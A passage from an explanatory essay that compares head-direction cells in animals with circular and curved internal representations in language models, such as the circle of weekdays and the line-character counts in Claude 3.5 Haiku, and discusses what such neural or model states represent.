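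The arena was square, so its walls were also at 90 and 180 degrees to one another. When the researchers moved rats to a circular arena, the peaks of 16 cells barely moved, and the peaks also persisted in the dark. The two peaks therefore do not come from the walls in view at the time. Earlier experience may still contribute, because the rats had been in the square arena first, and the cells studied by Zhang and colleagues show that experience of a layout can have a lasting effect on tuning. In the mice that Kornienko and colleagues recorded, the second peak was less permanent. Fourteen cells had two peaks, eight of them under only one of the light patterns.

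A two-peaked cell is not evidence for any of the other directions in the table. Its firing still gives information about head direction but, like an ordinary cell's, is ambiguous on its own. The joint activity of the two-peaked cells also formed a ring that matched head direction.

### Sounds, arousal and objects

Head-direction cells respond to more than direction. According to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *How memories are formed in the brain* (2024), a team at the University of Tübingen found that head-direction cells in the thalamus of mice fired in response to sounds and to a touch on the whiskers, while other neurons there did not. The head-direction cells were also more active when the mouse was aroused, for instance by meeting another mouse. Patricia Preston-Ferrer, one of the researchers, said the older idea that the cells encode only heading "provides an incomplete picture".

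In *Diversity and sensorimotor specialization of head direction cells in the mouse thalamus*, Hijazi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 individual cells with clicks while the mouse faced each cell's preferred direction. Fourteen fired faster, typically after about 15 milliseconds. These cells did not respond to the clicks when the head pointed elsewhere. Flashes of light affected 34 of 46 cells, making some fire faster and others more slowly.

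One view is that such cells still represent heading and nothing else. Suppose a click multiplies every cell's firing rate by the same factor g, so that cell i fires at

r_i = g × f_i(θ),

where f_i is its usual tuning curve. The population vector becomes g times as long but points the same way. The click has changed how strongly the cells signal a heading without changing which heading they signal. The finding that clicks have little effect outside a cell's preferred direction fits this well, because multiplying a rate near zero leaves it near zero.

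The other view is that the cells represent heading together with something else, such as whether anything noteworthy has just happened. The Tübingen researchers suggest that sensory information and arousal might reach the memory system through these cells. If neurons in that system respond to the extra spikes as a sign of importance, the same activity would represent heading for steering and importance for memory. So far, the evidence mostly shows that the cells carry this second kind of information. Nobody has yet shown that a later stage uses it, whereas homing errors provide some evidence that rats use the heading.

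Effects that differ from cell to cell are harder to explain on the first view. Siegenthaler, Denny and colleagues (2025), in *Visual objects refine head direction coding*, found that a visual object raised the firing rates of postsubicular head-direction cells whose preferred direction was aligned with it and lowered those of cells tuned to other directions. This could sharpen the signal when the mouse faces the object, but it could also bias the signal when the mouse faces slightly to one side.

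In the earlier example, four cells for north, east, south and west fire at 30, 20, 2 and 3 spikes per second and together signal a heading 31 degrees east of north. Suppose an object to the east raises the east cell's rate by 20 percent and lowers the others by 10 percent (invented figures). The vector now points 40 degrees east of north, although the head has not moved. If later stages simply read off this vector, they would receive a heading that is wrong by 9 degrees. If they allow for the object's effect, they could recover the true heading and also get information about the object from the difference in rates. Recordings from the head-direction cells alone cannot show which of these happens.

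### What the head is doing and what the animal takes it to be doing

"The head points north" and "the animal takes its head to point north" are different claims, because the animal can be wrong about where its head points. In a lit, familiar room the two claims nearly always agree, but they can differ when the animal's sense of direction drifts. According to *Integration of vestibular and visual cues for navigation, visual processing and perception*, drift may be why people lose their bearings in the dark.

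Neuroscientists often describe the cells in the second way. Jankowski and colleagues, like Cullen and Taube, say that the cells encode perceived heading, and Page and Jeffery describe the bump in their model as "representing current estimated" head direction. These phrases may mean that the cells' activity *is* the animal's estimate of where its head points. The activity would then be like a weather forecast, which is about the weather and is wrong if the weather turns out differently. The phrases may instead mean that the activity is *about* an estimate, like a newspaper report of a forecast, which can be accurate even when the forecast is wrong.

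If the cells' activity is the brain's estimate of head direction, it represents actual head direction and can be wrong about it. If the activity instead represents an estimate, there should be a separate estimate elsewhere in the brain that it could match or fail to match. A brain could work this way, and one could look for evidence in cases where the direction signaled by the cells differs from whatever guides the animal. Some rats have chosen the correct corner even though their cells' preferred directions had shifted. This might be an example, but those rats could also have been steering by a visible card.

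Resetting is a reason to prefer the first interpretation. When a landmark comes back into view, a drifted signal usually realigns with it. This makes sense if the signal is supposed to match the head's actual direction. If it were supposed to match only what the animal believed, it would already have been correct and needed no realignment.

### Two philosophical accounts of a drifted signal

Philosophers have tried to say in general what gives a state its content. Informational accounts start from what the state correlates with. On one version, associated with the philosopher Chris Eliasmith, a neural state represents whichever of its causes it depends on most strongly, statistically, across all conditions. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from what the system does. Shea looks for an outcome that the system produces reliably and that natural selection, learning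 or the animal's own survival has stabilised, such as getting home. A state's content is then the condition whose correlation with that state explains how the system achieves the outcome. (Shea also allows structural correspondence, like that between a map and a town, to play this role.)

The cells represent the same direction on both accounts when the signal is aligned with the actual direction of the head. The north cells then fire when the head points north, and this correlation also explains why a rat that follows them gets home.

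Suppose a rat leaves home in the dark and its signal drifts, so that the north cells fire when the head points 40 degrees east of north. On a purely informational account, what the cells represent depends on the period over which one measures the correlation. Over the rat's whole life, they have mostly fired when the head pointed north, so they represent north and are now wrong by 40 degrees. Over the last five minutes, they have fired only when the head pointed 40 degrees east of north, so by that measure they represent that direction and are right.

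A long period does not always help. If φ is the signalled direction, θ the head's actual direction and d the drift, then

φ = θ − d.

If d takes every value round the circle equally often, regardless of θ, the signalled direction by itself carries no information about the head's direction. But anyone who also knew d at a given moment could work out the head's direction exactly. An experimenter is in roughly this position when a cell's preferred direction wanders during a session and averaging over the whole session gives a flat tuning curve.

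An informational account also has to exclude some strong correlations. A head-direction cell's firing matches the activity of other head-direction cells, and probably the animal's estimate of its heading, more closely than it matches the head's measured direction. Nobody wants to conclude that the cells represent one another. Eliasmith's version avoids this by considering only causes outside the system, but then correlation alone no longer determines what the cells represent.

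On Shea's account, the better correlation matters only if it explains success. A rat gets home because its cells track the direction of its head, not because they agree with each other or with the rat's own estimate of its heading. When the rat misses home by the angle of the drift, the mismatch between the signal and the head's direction explains the failure. The drifted signal is therefore wrong, even if it has been drifting for longer than it was aligned.

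The accounts also differ on an offset that was present before the rat set out. If the offset stays constant throughout the trip, the rat still gets home, because the reference direction stayed the same between leaving and returning. On Shea's account, the cells then represent the head's direction relative to that reference, so the offset is not an error, whereas an informational account based on the rat's whole life would count it as one.

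This answer depends on the task. The same rat might later head for a goal whose direction it learned last week, when the signal was aligned differently with the room. The constant offset would then send it the wrong way, and the account would have to count the offset as an error in this task. A defender could accept that the signal has slightly different contents in the two tasks, or could say that its content is direction relative to whatever reference the animal was using when it stored the goal, which covers both cases.

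The functional account needs evidence about behaviour that an informational account does not. Getting home can be the outcome that fixes the content of the cells' signal only if rats use that signal to find their way, and the mild effects of many lesions leave some room for doubt that they do. A tuning curve can establish a correlation in eight minutes, but showing that a drifted signal is wrong also requires knowing what the animal does with it.

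## Language models: the circle of weekdays

Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday beside Monday. Experimenters can overwrite a model's activations to test directly whether later stages of the network use the circle and what a position on it represents, which is very hard to do in a rat.

### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles without searching for days in particular. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Because a circle needs a plane and each dictionary vector covers only one direction, the autoencoder tends to learn many similar vectors that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary vectors and rebuilt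 the activations from one group at a time.

In GPT-2 small (2019), one group of features represented the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle. Two other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B.

The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. Principal components are the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most, in descending order. The first component mainly reflected how strongly the group was active. That strength set the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, like the one head-direction cells trace in non-REM sleep.

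Engels and colleagues also asked when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as a place's latitude and longitude might be, or into two parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. When they scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on both criteria, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

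### Writing in a different day

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired each of the seven days of the week with intervals of one to seven days, which made 49 prompts, and made 144 month prompts the same way.

| Model | Weekday sums correct, of 49 | Month sums correct, of 144 |
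|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

They then intervened on Llama and Mistral at the token that names the day. First they fitted a probe that converts the activation into a point on a circle,

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. They overwrote that point with the point for another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the experimenters write in Friday. A model that takes the day from the circle should now answer Sunday instead of Wednesday.

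In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) exceeded the original answer's by 2.58 on average. In a typical case, that makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original (e^2.58 ≈ 13). With the plane that the autoencoder had found, the difference was 2.01, which makes the new answer about 7 times as probable. However, the autoencoder's plane transferred better to other layers. At layer 6 it still gave a difference of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect there.

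Engels and colleagues also tested points that do not occur naturally, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. At layer 5 of Mistral, the day the model ranked highest depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

This resembles pushing the bump in a fly. The prompt names Monday, but the activation has Friday's position on the circle, and the model answers as if the prompt had named Friday. The experiment goes beyond correlation by showing that the circle is enough to determine the day when the rest of the activation carries no information about it. It does not show that the model normally relies on the circle alone. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest because other parts of the activation might also carry the day and interfere.

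Swapping one day for another also does not show that the order of the days matters. The same intervention would work just as well if the days were arranged around the circle in a scrambled order and later layers had learned which position went with which day.

### Circles in models that cannot do the sums

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so it cannot have acquired them by learning to do that arithmetic. It may use them for something else, such as predicting which words are likely to follow "Monday".

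The circle can also form before a model learns the arithmetic. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) examined versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during training and found that the geometry of the months formed long before the model could answer questions such as which month comes three months after March.

### How word statistics can produce a circle

The likeliest source of these early circles is the company that words keep. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the mathematics for word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector and learn only from how often words appear near each other. The relevant score for words i and j is approximately

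M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The score is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Training adjusts the vectors until the inner product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is close to the score for those two words.

In Wikipedia, the score for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. April and June should therefore score about the same as October and December. To see why this produces a circle, suppose that months d apart had a score of exactly cos(2πd/12). The vectors

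w_i = (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

would then have the right inner products, because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b). These twelve vectors lie on a circle in calendar order.

The real scores instead fall off roughly exponentially with the interval. Matching them requires more pairs of coordinates, which cycle twice a year, three times a year and so on. The once-a-year pair varies most, so a plot of the two largest principal components shows a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in word embeddings and in the transformer Gemma 2 2B.

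Karkada and colleagues then set the score between every two months to zero, which removed the evidence that would seem to matter most. The word embeddings still arranged the months in a circle. The months' relations to the rest of the vocabulary are enough to recover their order, since words like "ski" appear more often near "December" than near "August", and words like "beach" appear more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The same reasoning could apply to weekdays, but these experiments tested only months.

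In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained a circle of months from an even cruder model. Its input was a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, without their order. The network had to compress this list into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. With ten times as many words as numbers, the words had to share directions, and giving similar directions to words that tend to occur together improved the reconstruction. "December", for example, then helped to reconstruct "Christmas". In networks that could use more than 1,000 numbers, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

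Other circles exist because a network computes with them. Prieto and colleagues also studied a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Every pair of numbers occurred together equally often in its training data, but the numbers still formed circles. Removing the sine and cosine values that made up the circles cut accuracy from 100 percent to 3 percent, while removing everything else cut it only to 94 percent.

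Prieto and colleagues call the circle in the second network "value-coding", because one can read a number off it, such as the sine of an angle. They call the months in the first network "presence-coding", because each feature indicates whether a word is present. The two kinds of circle can look the same on a plot. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together, but they leave separating the two kinds in full-sized language models to future work.

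A circle that arises from word statistics can still be useful. Later layers can learn to use it, and the interventions on Mistral and Llama show that they can read the day from it. But the shape is weak evidence of what a model does with the days, since word counts alone would produce it.

The arrangement also depends on the prompt, so it is not simply a fixed record of those counts. In *Context Is King* (2026), prompts specified that the seven days formed a cycle, a line or a branching tree, and the geometry changed to match. The effective number of dimensions over which the days spread should be about 1 for a line and at least 2 for a ring. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was 4.0 for the cycle and 1.5 for the line. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the values were 3.8 and 2.7, so the days only partially formed a line when the prompt specified one.

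### Adding in base 10

The obvious way for a model to do calendar arithmetic with a circle of weekdays would be to rotate around it. To find the day three days after Wednesday, the model could start at Wednesday's angle, add three-sevenths of a turn and arrive at Saturday. A turning signal moves the bump of activity around a ring attractor in a similar way.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does something else. They tested it on sums with weekdays, months and hours of the day. For intervals no longer than one full cycle, it answered 92, 82 and 97 percent correctly, respectively.

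To find where the model combines the starting month with the interval, they searched for a small set of directions in the activation whose contents they could swap between prompts, so that the model answered as if only the starting month had changed. At the last token of the prompt, this swap worked almost perfectly up to layer 18. After that layer's feed-forward network, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points and swapping the answer began to work instead, so the model had evidently done the sum in that network. However, the answers did not form a recognisable circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The circle of starting days was still present, but at the earlier token that named the day.

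At layer 18, the model computes an ordinary sum. For "six months after August" it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Transplanting from the months question into an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60 percent of cases. The transplants also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. A circle of months could not do this, because both numbers would be the same point on it.

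The transplants also helped locate the model's errors. The model answers "twenty months after October" wrongly, but in 63 percent of transplants from failed prompts like this one, the addition prompt produced the correct sum (30 for this example). For these prompts, the error seems to occur when the model converts the sum to a month.

Llama uses circles for arithmetic on days, months and hours, but the circles represent numbers. Each circle has a period T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 and places a sum n at the angle 2πn/T. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 14 and 24 share a position. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the feed-forward network, perform most of the computation. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. When Feucht and colleagues steered the circles towards a different sum, the day, month or hour in the answer changed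 to match, but they had to make the new signal ten times its natural size. They took this as a sign that other features also influence the answer.

These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day at the token that named it. Later layers may use the circle to identify which day the prompt mentions, then turn that day into a number and add. If so, the model uses each day's position on the circle as a label, and its sums don't rely on Tuesday lying between Monday and Wednesday on the circle.

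Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently. They did not test questions that require counting backwards or finding how far apart two months are, and they did not work out how the model converts the sum into a month.

### Smooth steering near the output

The order of the days does matter in the last layers of the same model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama's activations for each correct answer at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the model's outputs, each a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs also form a loop. Distances along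 the two loops had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations. The difference was larger for months, 0.89 compared with 0.53.

Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one day to another in small steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, an effect they call "teleportation". On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would lie 22 percent of the radius from the centre, far from any of the seven days. Over the whole path, straight steering took the outputs nearly three times as far from the model's natural outputs as curved steering did (0.93 against 0.34 on their measure).

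They also worked backwards from a smooth sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the fitted curve much more closely than a straight line did.

These experiments show that the curve is a good guide to steering at layer 28, but Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model's answer, close to the output. An activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday may just give each day some probability. They acknowledge that the outputs in their tasks are the concepts themselves, and that they did not manipulate any intermediate quantity from which the model computes something else.

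### Seven stable regions

In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the model uses the curve between the days at an earlier stage. They fitted the same kind of curve, but steered at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the token naming the day, and measured the effects at the end of the sentence. Most of their prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." rather than calendar sums, which force the model to output the name of a day and could for that reason alone make the results look like seven separate states.

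To move a sentence about one day to position u on the curve, they replaced its activation a with

a + σ(u) − c,

where σ(u) is the point on the curve and c is the average activation for the day in the sentence. They moved round the curve in equal steps. Near each day, a step made little difference to the output or to the activations in late layers. Between days, the same size of step made a large difference. The output therefore changed in a series of jumps, and the contrast became stronger in later layers. Steering at layer 28 produced a much smoother change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. The difference persisted when Gupta and colleagues used calendar sums.

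Gupta and colleagues also used the Jacobian to measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes in the activation. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later activation changes for a tiny change in each number of an earlier one, and its overall size measures sensitivity in all directions at once. They calculated it for points on, inside and outside the circle, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

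The strength of the pattern depends on the measure. For movements along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral was 6.7 times as sensitive. For all directions together, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the ratio along the curve was 1.34, and the other measures showed practically no difference.

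Much of the step pattern, but not all of it, comes from the seven day names the model can output. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these names from the output probabilities, the effect became much smaller, though the seven peaks remained.

The authors also point out that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are insensitive to small changes, or whether insensitivity reliably marks the regions that ordinary activations occupy. The high sensitivity between days might also come from the fitted curve, since another path from Monday to Tuesday could be smoother. They argue that this would still be a problem for anyone who uses such curves to interpret or steer a model.

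### Looking for something between the days

If the curve between Monday and Tuesday represents intermediate values, some inputs should produce activations there. Phrases that specify a time of day are the obvious ones to try, and Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In late layers of Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday. Most of their activations, however, clustered at the seven days, with nothing in between.

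Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with clock times in sentences such as "It was 9pm on Monday". The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle ran continuously through the week, each day would take up about 51 degrees, and 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees past noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the circle.

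They also tested whether the model uses the small part inside the plane. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they calculated the average hour the model predicted, then steered the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards the next or previous day. If the circle represented time continuously, this should have moved the prediction by up to 12 hours, but the prediction moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of equal size along the direction that separates "early" from "late", with its component along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day in a way it can use, but not as a position between two weekdays.

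Uncertainty might also produce an activation between two days, as when a sentence leaves open whether a flight is on Monday or Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke. At an even split, it was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite. When the days were two apart, its angle stayed about a fifth of a day from the nearest spoke, as before. Simple averaging of Monday and Wednesday would have given an activation pointing towards Tuesday, which the sentence never mentions.

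Five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. It was clearest for days two or three apart and less clear for adjacent days, whose spokes are too close together for the two groups of activations to separate cleanly.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for other concepts that might fill the gaps between days, using 32,799 excerpts from web pages that each ended in the name of a day. They replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days in turn, and found that the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together. The shift left the days' arrangement and orientation much the same, whereas moving a cue card rotates a rat's preferred directions. Before the researchers subtracted this shift, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the gaps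 seemed to be occupied. Subtracting it reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven separate clusters.

This search covered only the token that names the day. At later tokens the circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size, so anything there would be hard to see. Weekdays may also be a poor case for a continuous representation, since there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

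A head turning from north to east passes through every direction in between, so the bump's intermediate positions are easy to interpret as headings. The weekdays lie on their circle in calendar order, and moving a model's activations around the circle can change the model's answer, but nobody has established what a point between Monday and Tuesday represents, if anything.

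## Language models: counting characters in a line

The number of characters since the last line break resembles heading more closely than the day of the week does, because it describes the model's current position in the text, changes step by step, and has a correct value at every token. It is also useful to a language model, because much of the training text, such as emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width.

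Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, predicts where such lines end. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, and a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

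The prompt doesn't give the line width or the character count. The tokens vary in length and aren't labeled with their number of characters, and the only evidence of the width is where earlier lines ended. To test the model more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

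### A curve with two ends

Gurnee and colleagues searched a dictionary of ten million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, for features whose average activity varied smoothly with the character count. They found ten, each active over its own range of counts. At the word "called" in the example, a feature covering about 35 to 55 characters and another covering about 45 to 65 are both active. As with head-direction cells, one feature alone leaves the value ambiguous, and its neighbours narrow it down. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells on a track. The ranges widen as the count grows, so larger counts are represented less precisely.

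They also averaged the activations after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. A probe that chooses among the 150 counts has a typical error of about 5 characters.

The representation is curved, but a probe that assumes the counts lie along a straight line also does very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). To keep 150 values distinct on a straight line, the vectors would have to differ enormously in length, whereas a curve can separate neighbouring values while keeping all the vectors about equally long.

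The choice of variable also mattered. Gurnee and colleagues first probed for quantities such as a mixture of position and line width, and made little progress until they saw from the features that the model represents the two separately.

### Adding up token lengths

Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, do most of the counting. At the start of a line, each important head in the first layer attends to the preceding line break. After a few tokens, it begins to spread its attention over the most recent tokens instead, so strong attention to the line break means the line is still short. The head's output is in effect an estimate of the number of characters so far, based on about four characters per token and corrected for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

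One head attends to the line break for about four tokens. During that time, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and disfavours counts of 30 to 80. About eight tokens into the line, when the head no longer attends to the break, its output favours a count of about 40. If the recent tokens are short, the output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35.

The heads switch at different points along the line of text, so the sum of their outputs is more accurate than any one output. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The output of each first-layer head varies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

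### Comparing the count with the width

At each line break, the activation carries the width of the line that just ended, on a curve much like the one for the count. Later "boundary heads" compare this width with the count. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on the inner product of a vector computed from the current token and a vector computed from the earlier one.

A simplified version shows why curves help. Suppose count i sits on a circle at angle ai and width k at angle ak, with a small enough that the values do not wrap round. If the head rotates the count forward by aε, the inner product is

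cos(a(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak where they match.

The real count and width curves have more dimensions, but the boundary heads still shift one curve along the other. Before the shift, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25. After the shift, it is close to 1 when the width is slightly greater than the count, so the heads attend to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches.

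One boundary head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left in the line. Other heads have different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes the two cases. The fly's steering circuit similarly compares shifted copies of the fly's heading with a goal.

Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where a line break belonged and one where it did not, the boundary ranked them correctly 91 percent of the time. Some errors occurred because the model had predicted the wrong next word. The researchers did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how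 it handles words made of several tokens.

### Writing in a different count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the activation to zero along the count's directions in one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt without changing the text. If μ_c is the average activation for count c, they replaced the activation a with

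a − μ_42 + μ_c.

The researchers changed the count in three early layers, and changed it at the preceding word, "also", to match. If the model relies on this count, a value of 41 or less should leave room for "aluminum", although the line has 42 characters. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. The output therefore follows the internal count when it differs from the true count. Changing the representation of the characters remaining also changed the prediction.

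Experiments can also change the target length that the model compares with its current position. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B two random strings of equal length, followed by a third that the model had to end. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings were shorter. When the original strings were 30, 40 or 50 characters long, the model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, which was between 10 and 24 characters. The current position was unchanged, so the experiment resembles moving a fly's goal signal rather than its heading signal.

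The three attention heads also track how many words remain when the model has to write a sentence of a set length. Their output signals the approaching end of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables, but Dunefsky and colleagues did not intervene in those cases. These findings partly meet Yetman's demand for more than one task.

### The count in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for a representation of the character count in open-weight models, using text with lines of up to 150 characters.

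| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe for the count (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 (smallest size) |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 |

The two Pythia models carry about the same amount of information about the count, but the larger one predicts line breaks far better. A probe score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses the count. The largest GPT-2 does much worse than the smaller Pythia 410M, so size does not fully explain performance. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

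In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation in Llama 3.1 8B, where three dimensions hold most of the curve. Removing those three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues also trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error to just 12.9, so the imperfect helix cannot account for most of the original model's mistakes. Many may come from its estimate of the line width, since its error averaged 32.9 characters when it had only one to three earlier lines from which to infer that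 width.

Not all ordered quantities have such a clear curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) found one for the depth of nested brackets but not for the size of numbers. They attribute the bracket curve to the tokens themselves, because particular bracket characters tend to occur at particular depths. A character count, by contrast, depends on everything since the last line break. Removing the main directions for number size still made a probe much less accurate, so a successful ablation does not show that the values lie in order. Bassi and Tomar measured the effect of ablation only on probes, not on what the models write.

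### Two characters that disrupt the count

Gurnee and colleagues also produced errors by changing the text, in what they call "visual illusions". They found that some counting heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. These characters appear in diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, and where it can make sense to start measuring a line after the marker.

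Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt did not change the length of the lines, so a line break was still correct. The model had given the break a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. With "@@" present, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a break.

To test whether any stray characters would disrupt the prediction, the researchers tried 180 different pairs in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly associated with code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that received more attention from the heads also tended to have a larger effect on the prediction.

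This correlation supports the proposed mechanism but does not prove it. Code symbols could both draw these heads' attention and lead the model to predict a different kind of text, in which a line break is less likely for other reasons. A second test makes that explanation less plausible. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, and the marker misled it there too. If the part after the marker was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text as shorter, so its answers seem to depend on the length measured from the marker.

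In the "aluminum" prompt, it is less clear which quantity is wrong. The heads that attended to the marker normally attend from one line break to the previous one, which is how the model measures the width of a finished line. If they measured from the marker instead, the width would be too small. The current count of 42 could then exceed that width, and the boundary heads, which respond when the count is just below the width, might not respond. If the marker instead made the current count too low, the model would behave as if the line had more room. Either error could make a line break less likely here.

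Gurnee and colleagues did not report the decoded count or width after inserting the marker. The output no longer fit the true lengths, but nobody has shown that it matched a particular wrong value inside the model. Valerio and Taube did find such a match in rats, between head-direction cells and homing errors. The best evidence that the output follows the model's internal character count is still the experiment that wrote a different count into the model.

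Whether the marker causes a misrepresentation depends on what the heads represent. The better candidate is the distance from the last line break, because the model uses the count to decide whether a word fits on the line, and this distance explains why it usually succeeds. A stray "@@" in ordinary prose does not give the line any more room, so a count that starts there is wrong. It would be correct if the heads instead represented the distance from the last line break or marker.

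### Where the comparison with heading breaks down

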